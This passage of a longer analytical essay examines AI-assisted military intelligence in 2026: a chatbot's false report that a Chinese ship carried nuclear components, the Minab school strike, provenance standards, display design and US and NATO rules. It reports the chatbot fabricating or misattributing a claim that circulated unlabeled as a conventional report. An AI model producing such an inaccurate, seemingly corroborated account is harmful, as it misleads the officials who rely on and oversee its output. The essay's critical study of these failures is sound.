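In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* a case from the spring that clearly involved an AI tool. A false report about a Chinese ship's cargo had circulated across the US military. Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of them and another source said military planes were in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

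The false report began when an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the command's Pacific branch and describes the request as an analysis of the manifest itself. The difference could matter, because intelligence about a manifest might be an intercepted conversation in which somebody describes the cargo incorrectly. The exact wording of the question is not public.

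The chatbot combined open-source intelligence with the government's secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

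According to CNN, officials discovered the error when they "dug deeper" into the report shortly before the planned operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead says a special operations analyst discovered it. That looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence, in which the analyst wrote the report. CNN doesn't make clear what prompted the officials to look. If they routinely examine the evidence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if someone questioned the report only by chance, the next false report might get through.

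The officials also learned only then that AI had helped produce the report, so the report presumably wasn't clearly labeled as AI-assisted. Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report as accurate.

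One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN itself wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese ship could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident. Nobody can test these predictions because the ship continued its voyage, but the preparations show that people could act on a false report before anyone examined its basis.

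### What might have gone wrong inside the chatbot

The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made up its conclusion. The CNN passage quoted by Slashdot says only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material on board. Schuler notes that CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, which makes it difficult to tell what kind of mistake this was.

The model might have invented the nuclear connection or repeated a false claim from an open source. It might also have confused the ship with another of a similar name, or mistaken industrial equipment with civilian uses for weapons parts. Source grades could help if the model repeated a false claim, but not if it drew an unsupported conclusion from accurate documents, because every source could deserve an A.

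For the same reason, grading the chatbot as another witness would be a mistake. Source reliability depends partly on access, and the chatbot had no access to the ship beyond the documents it read. Its answer was an inference from those documents, so a reader who counted it as a third piece of evidence, alongside the open-source material and the intercepts, would count the same material twice.

Feng quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends checking information against multiple sources. This is sound advice, but the chatbot had already combined at least two kinds of intelligence. The signals intelligence might have established only the ship's name and route, and the nuclear claim might have come from elsewhere or had no source. A summary that cites both kinds of intelligence could look corroborated even if neither supports the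 claim about the cargo. A checker needs to know which statement each document supports, not just how many documents the software used.

Nuclear smuggling is rare, which also makes a report like this harder to believe. Even a tool that seldom raises a false alarm can be wrong about most of the ships it flags. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot correctly flags 90 per cent of ships that carry nuclear components and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that don't. If one in 100 ships that analysts ask about carries nuclear components, about 48 per cent of the flags will be right. If one in 10,000 does, less than 1 per cent will be right.

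### How well the ship story is supported

Many outlets covered the incident, but the coverage examined here traces back to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), for example, is a story by the news agency AFP that attributes its account to CNN. An analyst who counted each article as independent confirmation would make the circular reporting error. CNN had four sources, but readers can't tell whether each knew about the incident first-hand or some had heard about it from the others.

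The military has neither confirmed nor denied the account. Schuler says the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN, while Raw Story says they declined to comment. CENTCOM did not immediately respond to AFP. The central facts of the Minab strike have broader support, because several news organisations investigated it separately and satellite pictures show the change at the site.

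CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. They warned that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. Schuler reports that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The sources' claim of earlier errors makes it less likely that the false ship report was a one-off, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many reports analysts have written with chatbots or how many false ones were stopped earlier.

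More people can now produce such reports. The Jerusalem Post notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to its three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. If one AI-assisted report in 10,000 contained a serious undetected error, 100,000 reports would contain about ten such errors.

### Would better use of confidence scores have helped?

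No public evidence shows that a misleading confidence score played a part in either case, whether by moving the school up a target list or by appearing beside the chatbot's answer and persuading someone to intercept the ship. The ship case does fit the broader concern that analysts can lose sight of where a claim came from, because officials initially did not recognise that a claim in a standard report was a machine's inference. The Minab strike fits that concern less well, because the origin of the official entry was known. The entry was out of date, and a trained analyst's correction was stuck in another system.

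The cases also expose the limits of some simple rules:

| Rule | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer official records to public material | Would have favoured the outdated entry | Unclear, because the chatbot used both open and secret material |
| Reject items with low confidence scores | No score is publicly known | No score is publicly known |
| Warn users about old records | The system reportedly did, and commanders bypassed the warnings | Probably irrelevant to a newly written report |
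| Label conclusions drawn by AI | Would not have corrected the database entry | Could have prompted an earlier check |
| Look for contradicting public information | Could have revealed the school | Depends on what public records showed about the cargo |

Always preferring official sources would have been especially harmful in Minab, because the public material was right. Suppose staff had put the chance that the building was now a school at 2 per cent, and then found a business listing for a school at that address. If such a listing would appear 60 per cent of the time when a school was there and 1 per cent of the time when it wasn't, its likelihood ratio would be 60, and the probability of a school would rise to 55 per cent. A filter that removed unverified public material would have excluded the listing.

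Trusting public listings over military records would be no better, because an enemy could then protect a barracks by registering it online as a school. But a public listing that is far too weak to justify a strike by itself could still be strong enough to make staff order a new satellite picture before one. How reliable a source needs to be therefore depends partly on what a commander intends to do with the information. If a doubtful report turns out to be false, it usually does much less harm by delaying a strike on a fixed building by a day than by sending an armed team onto a foreign ship.

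The unpublished inquiry could still change the assessment of Minab. Investigators might have records of what the commanders saw, including the date of the entry, the wording of any warning, and any score or ranking. If the software displayed a high score for the school and hid the date, the strike would be direct evidence that confidence scores can conceal weak intelligence. If it displayed a clear warning and no score, the main failure would lie with the people who bypassed the warning and the systems that kept the analyst's correction out of the database.

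## Which designs keep the source visible to the analyst?

Officials learned only shortly before the planned boarding that a chatbot had helped write the report on the Chinese ship. They could have found out earlier from one line at the top of the report, which would have required almost no time or space. Other ways to keep a source visible take up screen space, computing power or an analyst's time, and in at least one experiment a more informative display led to worse decisions.

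### Two screens for the same reports

Suppose the social media post and the attaché's report agree that the battalion has left its depot but disagree about its direction. A screen that ranks reports by how sure the software is of its reading would show this:

| Rank | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battalion has left the depot, heading north | 0.97 |
| 2 | Battalion has left the depot, heading east | 0.70 |

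A screen with separate labels could show this:

| | Social media post | Attaché's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Left the depot, heading north | Left the depot, heading east |
| Source reliability | D: 20 of 50 checked claims were true | B: 19 of 20 checked reports were true |
| Information credibility | 3: nothing else confirms it | 3: nothing else confirms it |
| Software's reading | 97% sure of the wording | 70% sure of the wording (poor scan) |
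| Origin | One channel, with six reposts | The attaché's own observation |
| Human check | None | None |
| Conflict | Attaché reports a different direction | Post gives a different direction |

With only the scores, a commander would probably look north. The labels show that the attaché has a much better record and that the lower score comes from a bad scan. They also make the next steps clearer. Someone can read the scan in a minute to settle the wording, and a satellite pass might settle the direction.

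The drawback is clutter, because two scores have become fourteen entries and an analyst may have hundreds of reports to look through. The experiments closest to this problem mostly concern uncertainty about what an object is, not the reliability of whoever reported it, and their results are mixed. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2002 experiment in which people identified radar contacts better when the icons were degraded or blended to show uncertainty. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, also supports showing people how uncertain an AI prediction is. But the researchers used the known answers to make the uncertainty figures accurate, which nobody can do in a war, and they warn that badly calibrated figures would probably harm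 decisions.

A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, found that static symbols generally worked better than animated ones. In one target identification task it describes, people did worse when designers added a written confidence label to a symbol that already showed uncertainty. The reviewers suggest information overload as a possible reason. If two versions of one measure can be too much, seven labels per report almost certainly would be. A sensible compromise might be to keep the source's letter and any conflict on the main display, and show the other labels only when they are unusual, such as a reading score below 0.8.

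### When there are only minutes to decide

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) explains that air-defence operators may have a few minutes to identify an object from uncertain sensor data, and that a late or wrong decision can have severe consequences. A soldier under fire has no time to compare Admiralty grades, and Gardony, Whitig and Okano, in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, consider a more compressed display for soldiers who wear augmented-reality headsets. Future software could fuse several data sources into a yes-or-no threat assessment with one estimate of its uncertainty.

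Besides speed, a single number offers consistency, because a formula treats the same inputs the same way every time. Somebody has to combine the evidence eventually, and people do this inconsistently. The Army captains in Samet's experiment contradicted their own earlier probabilities in about a third of cases.

The confidence score can also reflect how reliable the sources are. If software discounts the post and the attaché's report for their sources' reliability and combines them with Dempster's rule, "east" gets a belief of about 0.55 and "north" about 0.18, with the rest undecided. A display that reads "East, 0.55, sources disagree" takes a second to read and is far better than a list with the post on top. The score still depends on estimated reliability values, and an analyst who has time should be able to click on it to see them.

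Neither of the 2026 cases required this kind of speed. A ship takes days or weeks to cross an ocean, and the Minab school was a fixed building. A force could therefore use composite scores for incoming missiles and still require separate labels for buildings.

### A record of origin that travels with the item

The screen can show labels only if the programs behind it have kept them. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives programs a common vocabulary for recording provenance, which is where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. An "entity" is a thing, such as a video or a sentence. An "activity", such as a run of the truck detector, uses or produces entities. An "agent" is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an entity or activity. Named relations connect the three.

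Part of the graph for the anonymous truck video might look like this:

```
summary sentence    -- wasDerivedFrom -->     match to battalion
match to battalion  -- wasDerivedFrom -->     truck detection (0.96)
truck detection     -- wasDerivedFrom -->     video
video               -- wasAttributedTo -->    anonymous account (F)

truck detection     -- wasGeneratedBy -->     detector run
detector run        -- used -->               video
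detector run        -- wasAssociatedWith -->  detector, version 3
```

Each arrow points from a record to something it depends on. A program can follow the arrows from the summary sentence to the anonymous account in four steps and print the account's F grade beside the sentence. PROV has no built-in field for an Admiralty grade, but developers can add their own attributes to attach the letter to the account and the digit to the claim, along with the date and the evaluator's name.

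If staff discover that the account belongs to an enemy intelligence service, a program can also trace the arrows backwards to list every match and summary that relied on the account. The same search would help if version 3 of the detector turned out to mistake buses for trucks. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) recommends recording both the source and the version for anything a model extracts from data, because errors can spread from one stage of an analysis to the next. It also recommends checking for relevant records that the model left out, which would not appear in a graph of the records it used.

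The main drawback is that every program on the route has to write its part of the graph, so one supplier's matching tool can break the path for everyone if it doesn't. A complete graph can also be wrong, because PROV describes provenance without checking whether the description is true. If the connector stored only the data seller's name, the graph goes no further back than the seller.

### Grouping reports with a common origin

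Software can use a provenance graph to trace each report to its origin and show seven copies of the channel's post as one entry marked "1 origin, 7 posts". This guards against circular reporting because the software can then apply one discount to the whole group.

Many reposts arrive without a record of what they copied. Software can guess by comparing files or looking for similar wording or shared mistakes, but a wrong guess can hide real corroboration. If two independent accounts report the battalion's departure, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together they raise the probability from 10 to 50 per cent. If the software wrongly treats one as a copy, the probability rises only to 25 per cent.

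The display should distinguish recorded links between reports from suspected ones. It could label a recorded link "reposted from this channel" and a suspected one "similar wording, may share an origin", so that analysts know which links to check. Analysts also need a way to split a group of linked reports, and the software should keep the split if the next update proposes the same group again.

### Protecting secret sources

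Intelligence services have good reason to hide where some reports come from. A label such as "attended Tuesday's meeting at the depot" could identify an agent if only four people were there. If a force sends full provenance with every item, any of Maven's more than 100,000 users could leak it.

An analyst can judge a report fairly well without knowing the agent's name. The system could show the Admiralty grade, the type of source and the number of independent origins, and restrict the rest to staff with the right clearance. NATO's version of Maven already complies with standards for attaching confidentiality labels to data, so it could presumably attach a reliability grade in a similar way.

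Reports with a common origin are harder to handle. If two agencies unknowingly use the same informant and both withhold the name, an analyst will count one source as two. A shared code number would expose the duplication, but anyone who collected all the reports under that number could work out what the informant had access to, and perhaps who it was. A safer design would keep the numbers on a protected server that reveals only whether two reports share an origin. A spy could still learn something from enough queries, so the server would need to limit and log them. Checking the server would also add a delay, which matters more to an air-defence crew than to an analyst writing a weekly assessment.

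### Links from every sentence of a summary

A language model's summary can cite a report after each sentence, so a reader can check who made the claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how source links affect people's judgement. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it had links to three sources.

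| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Sources only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Links alone led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But when the answer also included a fluent explanation, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with neither links nor an explanation. An intelligence summary resembles the answers with both, because it is mostly explanation.

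Participants opened the links in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the version. Without an explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found even less checking. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant citations, while others got links the researchers took at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10 per cent of the answers that had any.

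Citations nonetheless increased trust, even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer, but it's unclear from the experiment whether the check revealed a problem or they checked because they already had doubts. A force that adds links to its summaries could therefore end up with analysts who trust the summaries more but still don't read the reports.

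Links also take time, even when few people use them. When shown without an explanation, they added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. At those rates, a person reviewing 1,000 items would need between three and eight extra hours, while Palantir's technology chief says one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours.

The evidence that the link opens also matters. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes BLIP, a tool that supplies provenance for answers a model draws from documents. Eight people checked answers with BLIP's evidence, with passages chosen by an ordinary retrieval system, or with no evidence. They judged that BLIP gave the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, far more often than the retrieval system did. One participant complained that a retrieved passage "looks more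 like a search result than provenance". When the evidence was missing or inadequate, people often went back to keyword search. They also found long evidence hard to interpret, even when the tool had cut it to the minimum. Eight people are too few to measure how many errors such a tool would prevent, but their complaints are specific enough to help designers.

For video, *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* suggests thumbnails or short highlight reels that link to the original footage. Instead of searching through an hour of recording, an analyst could then go straight to the frame in which the detector found a truck.

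The experiments on links suggest putting the most important fact about the source in the sentence itself, as in "An anonymous account with no track record posted that the battalion left on Tuesday." If the summary instead says "The battalion left on Tuesday" and adds a link, only the minority of readers who click will learn where the claim came from. The added description makes a summary slower to read. A model may also drop it, so a program should compare each sentence with the grade in the provenance record before the summary reaches the user.

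### Dates and named people on verified records

When a screen marks something as "verified", the analyst should be able to see who checked it, when and how. A useful rule is that software may suggest this status but only a named person can grant it. That person would state whether they had confirmed the claim with an independent source, authenticated a file or approved a database entry. Anything software later added to the record would start as unverified. If it matched trucks to a battalion's file, for example, the match would be unverified even if analysts had approved the rest of the file.

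Each record also needs separate dates for the observation and the latest check, because a single "last updated" date can mislead. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a compound's name in 2025, an entry based on pictures from 2013 would appear to date from 2025. Designers could set a different review period for each kind of record, since a mobile missile launcher's position may be worthless after an hour, while a runway will probably stay where it is for years.

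Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, so showing a date may not be enough. A picture could be more persuasive. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, cites a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September, which found that a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings at the site. A screen could have shown this image beside the one used for the official entry.

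The rule about named people is limited by analysts' time. If a proper check takes five minutes and 10,000 new items arrive each day, a force needs more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts to check them all. It would have to reserve verified status for items that could affect a serious decision and leave the others visibly unverified. Analysts might also approve records without much thought, as the officers who graded most of their reports B2 may have done. No experiment described here tested whether a signature makes people check more carefully. The surer benefit of a signature is that a colleague with doubts knows whom to contact.

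### Content credentials for pictures and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for signed provenance records in media files, usually called content credentials. A camera or editing program that supports the standard creates a manifest, which lists details such as the device that made the file and any later edits. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. Another program can then check whether the file still matches the hash and whose certificate was used for the signature.

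This could help with altered satellite images such as the fake picture of the US radar base in Qatar. If the satellite company signed its pictures, a forger could not change one and keep a valid company signature. But the forger could still publish the altered picture with no credential, and most viewers wouldn't notice.

A missing credential is weak evidence of a fake. Suppose 5 per cent of genuine phone videos from a war zone have credentials and no fake does. A video without one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and an analyst who started at 50 per cent should lower the probability that it is genuine only to about 49. Many websites remove credentials when users upload a file, and a witness in occupied territory may remove them to avoid arrest. A filter that accepted only videos with credentials would exclude most of what those witnesses send.

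Content with a valid signature can still be false. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, or film real trucks and lie about the date in the caption. An enemy ministry can sign its own propaganda. An analyst still has to grade the signer and the claim separately.

Analysts will have to judge many unsigned pictures by other means. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts judged images one at a time as real or AI-generated and rated their confidence. They made 2,544 judgements, about 80 each, and training made them better at telling the two kinds of image apart. This evidence is unusually direct because the participants were working analysts. But the experiment tested only whether they could recognise synthetic images, not whether they could recognise a real photograph of the wrong depot.

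### Alerts when sources disagree

People seem to respond to contradictions they can see. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three answers, so the questions may explain part of the difference, but the result supports showing analysts a conflict instead of hiding it in an average.

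Software could issue an alert when the conflict calculated by Dempster's rule exceeds a threshold, but that threshold should depend on the harm that would follow if the weaker source were right. The conflict can never be larger than the belief in the weaker report. For the post and the attaché's report, it is 0.388 × 0.665, or about 0.26. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a source with a reliability below 0.5 could never trigger an alert, so a public listing for a school might never trigger one when it contradicts an official entry for a barracks. Before a strike, the threshold should be low enough for even a doubtful listing for a school to trigger an alert.

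Low thresholds produce false alarms, and people who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose 10 entries in a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a program flags nine of them. If it also flags 20 per cent of the correct entries, staff receive 207 alerts, of which about 4 per cent are right. Checking them all at 15 minutes each takes almost 52 hours. If the program still flags the same nine errors but only 2 per cent of the correct entries, staff receive about 29 alerts, of which nearly a third are right, and one person can check them in a little over seven hours.

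A force also needs people to read the alerts. According to Torpey, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team at the Pentagon reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Designers can reduce the work of reviewing alerts by combining those with the same cause and stating the contradiction in each one. They can also require a written reason before anyone dismisses an alert about a school or hospital. This rule is meant to slow people down, but if it applied to every minor discrepancy, they would probably paste in the same sentence each time.

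### What changed in Maven after Minab

Torpey reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. Both statements can be true if people chose the candidates, the software organised the list, and people then approved the strikes.

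Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, however, it added functions that do something very close to identifying deficiencies. They review the underlying intelligence again, look for reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports more broadly that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source material about civilian activity around potential targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Both articles draw on Bloomberg's reporting.

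The open-source material addresses the Minab error well, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the public accounts don't give the number of anomalies, false alerts or missed errors. Repeated checks also need computing power on secure machines. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called this one of the department's biggest challenges.

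The upgraded Maven still can't correct the official intelligence database. If Maven flags a building as a school, the database will list it as a "military facility" until the people responsible for the entry change it. Another program that copies the entry before then will receive the old label without Maven's warning. An analyst who resolves an alert in Maven may also believe the problem is solved, as the analyst who recorded the change at Minab in 2019 may have.

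If Maven were allowed to rewrite the database, one false listing or model error could become an official record for every user. A safer design would send the contradiction and its evidence to the database's staff, mark the entry as disputed in every connected system, and keep the mark until a named person accepts or rejects the correction. The public accounts do not show whether the military has such a procedure. In a July letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a potential target, and what review follows a report.

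## What do the rules require, and who checks?

US intelligence agencies have detailed rules on describing sources, which owe much to a failure that did not involve AI. In 2000 and 2001, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency received his accounts from the Germans and circulated almost 100 reports based on them without establishing whether he was truthful. He had invented the story, but both a US intelligence estimate of October 2002 and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003 relied on it.

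A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction reported in March 2005 that CIA officers had doubted Curveball before the speech, but that their doubts never reached Powell. The estimate and the speech also used claims from another source, whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody had withdrawn that source's reports, so they still looked like corroboration.

In December 2004, Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and called for reviews of how well analysts describe the reliability of their sources. The director's office (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations, issued its first directive on sourcing in October 2007, according to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*.

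### What analysts must write about a source

The current version is ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote names the originator and gives a date and an identifier, so a reader with the right clearance can retrieve the document. Analysts should cite the most original usable source. For the farmer's story about the depot, that would be the patrol's report rather than the news site that repeated it.

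Each endnote also needs a "source descriptor", a short account of the source's quality, unless the main text already has one. It can cover access, motive, expertise, possible deception and whether the information is still current. Analysts should use a descriptor when the information is much older than the document that contains it, as with a 2026 target entry based on pictures from 2013. For a secret source, they must take the descriptor from the original report and explain any substantial change, so that doubts about the source are less likely to be lost when later documents repeat the claim.

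The directive strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of all the sources together, including which ones conflict and which ones matter most. The reader of a fused product needs this summary more than anything else, because a list of forty endnotes would not show that the main conclusion depends on one of them.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a companion directive numbered 203, requires analysts to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. It also sets seven probability ranges, which differ from both the British and NATO ranges. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, "We have high confidence that the battalion will probably cross the river" breaks this rule. A screen that shows "confidence: 0.96" without explaining what the number measures can cause the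 same confusion, though the directive was not written for screens.

Neither directive requires the Admiralty code. American analysts describe a source in words, which can convey more than a letter grade such as B but are harder for a program to sort or combine.

### Open sources and text written by AI

Since December 2024, a separate standard, ICS 206-01, has governed how agencies cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research says the older directives didn't specify how to cite social media posts, disclose the use of an AI tool, or handle data that a company has repackaged. Babel Street, which sells software for open-source research, illustrates the standard with a source description that names an AI platform and reproduces the analyst's prompt.

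A note like that would have shown readers of the false report on the Chinese ship that a chatbot was involved, but not where the claim about nuclear components came from. A prompt records what the analyst asked, not which documents shaped the answer, and the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day. The analyst would still have to save the answer and cite the documents behind each statement. Directive 206 helps a little by requiring agencies to keep a record of any changeable source they cite, such as a web post or a chat transcript, for at least a year.

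ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to find the original sources of data they buy from companies and to assess the data's quality. A connector that stored only the seller's name would make that duty very hard to meet.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the broadest rule on AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, for example with a watermark, but they can omit this notice for operational or security reasons. They must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

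It is unclear whether this rule covered the ship report. The directive binds the 18 intelligence agencies, and US Special Operations Command is not one of them, although the DIA employs many of the intelligence staff at such commands. The directive also largely exempts free public chatbots that staff use lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else, but that exemption probably did not apply here because the chatbot had secret intercepts to work with. The analyst or the command apparently broke the directive if it applied. Otherwise, a report could circulate across the military without the directive requiring anyone to disclose that AI had helped write it.

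Jack Shanahan, the former Project Maven leader, had warned of something similar before the ship incident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that AI-written material can enter wider assessments without attribution and influence nuclear planning. At a minimum, he wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

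### Are these rules in force, and do they cover a live screen?

FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the published rules, gives these as the current versions. Directive 203 has had technical amendments since 2015, including one that requires annual training. Directive 505 is less secure because it takes its risk-management framework from a 2024 national security memorandum by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026 together with "associated guidance". The directive also rests on a statute that makes the director responsible for AI policy, so it did not automatically lapse. ODNI listed it in April, before the rescission, and ODNI's *Policies* page carries a notice that its policies are under review.

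| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind a live targeting display? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 (2015) | Analytic products of the intelligence agencies | Only for analysis that an agency supplies to it |
| Directive 206 (2015) | Types of finished product on a central list | Only if an agency has put it on the list |
| ICS 206-01 (2024) | Citations of public and commercial data | Only for the products that feed it |
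| Directive 505 (2025) | AI that the agencies build, buy or use | Perhaps for parts that an agency runs |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomy in weapon systems | Generally not, because planning software is not a weapon |

Directive 206 defines an analytic product broadly enough to include databases and interactive publications, so a display's form does not exclude it. But the analytic staff of an intelligence agency must have created the product, the agency must have reviewed it, and it must belong to a listed type. A Maven map that a military command assembles from detections, intercepts and its own planning data would seldom meet all three conditions. The DIA's target database comes closer, since an intelligence agency maintains it for outside users, but the public directive does not include the list of types needed to determine whether it qualifies.

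An agency can issue even a covered product without its sources in a crisis or during urgent military operations. It must then reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. At the average pace of the first 38 days of the war in Iran, US forces would strike about 10,000 targets in 30 days.

### National policy on military AI

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems, and it sets up a way to waive internal requirements that Congress has not written into law. A testing or documentation rule that exists only as Pentagon policy is therefore easier to waive than one in a statute.

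In June the president followed with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current US policy on AI in national security. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster, make sure it is reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for its use. "Reliability" here means that a system performs as required without failing. A program that accurately copies a false report from an unreliable source could satisfy that definition. The memorandum does not require showing users how far to trust a source.

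The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials may keep those methods secret, and public accounts do not show whether either deadline was met. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more favourable. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the part about accountability.

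NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", commits members to AI that people can understand and review, including its sources and procedures. This principle comes closer to addressing the loss of source labels than anything in the American memorandum. But it is a political commitment with no inspector to check compliance, and it does not specify which labels a screen must show.

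The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Polish headquarters can therefore run Maven without meeting the act's requirements on record-keeping and human oversight. The exclusion would not cover a border police force that used the same software for civilian work.

### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a force uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this duty as customary law that binds the United States anyway.

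What is "feasible" depends on a force's time, resources and access. A crew under missile attack may have seconds and one radar track, whereas planners choosing a building from a list may have weeks and a satellite archive. The analysis argues that relying on years-old data about a fixed site is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify when US forces could observe the area and ordinary commercial images showed a school. It counts the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building.

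The American reading gives commanders more discretion. An attack satisfies the obligation if it is based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, since commanders can act only on what they know at the time. The dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable. A commander might say that the official database listed a military site and that staff had reviewed the entry several times. Critics can answer that the risk of outdated entries was well known. In 1999, for example, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an old map.

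How a screen presents its sources can affect this legal test. If there is doubt whether a school or a similar place has a military use, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it has none. An officer who sees the label "military facility" beside a public listing for a school has a reason to doubt the label. If the screen hides the listing because it is the weaker source, the officer sees no reason to doubt the label or apply the presumption, although the evidence is the same.

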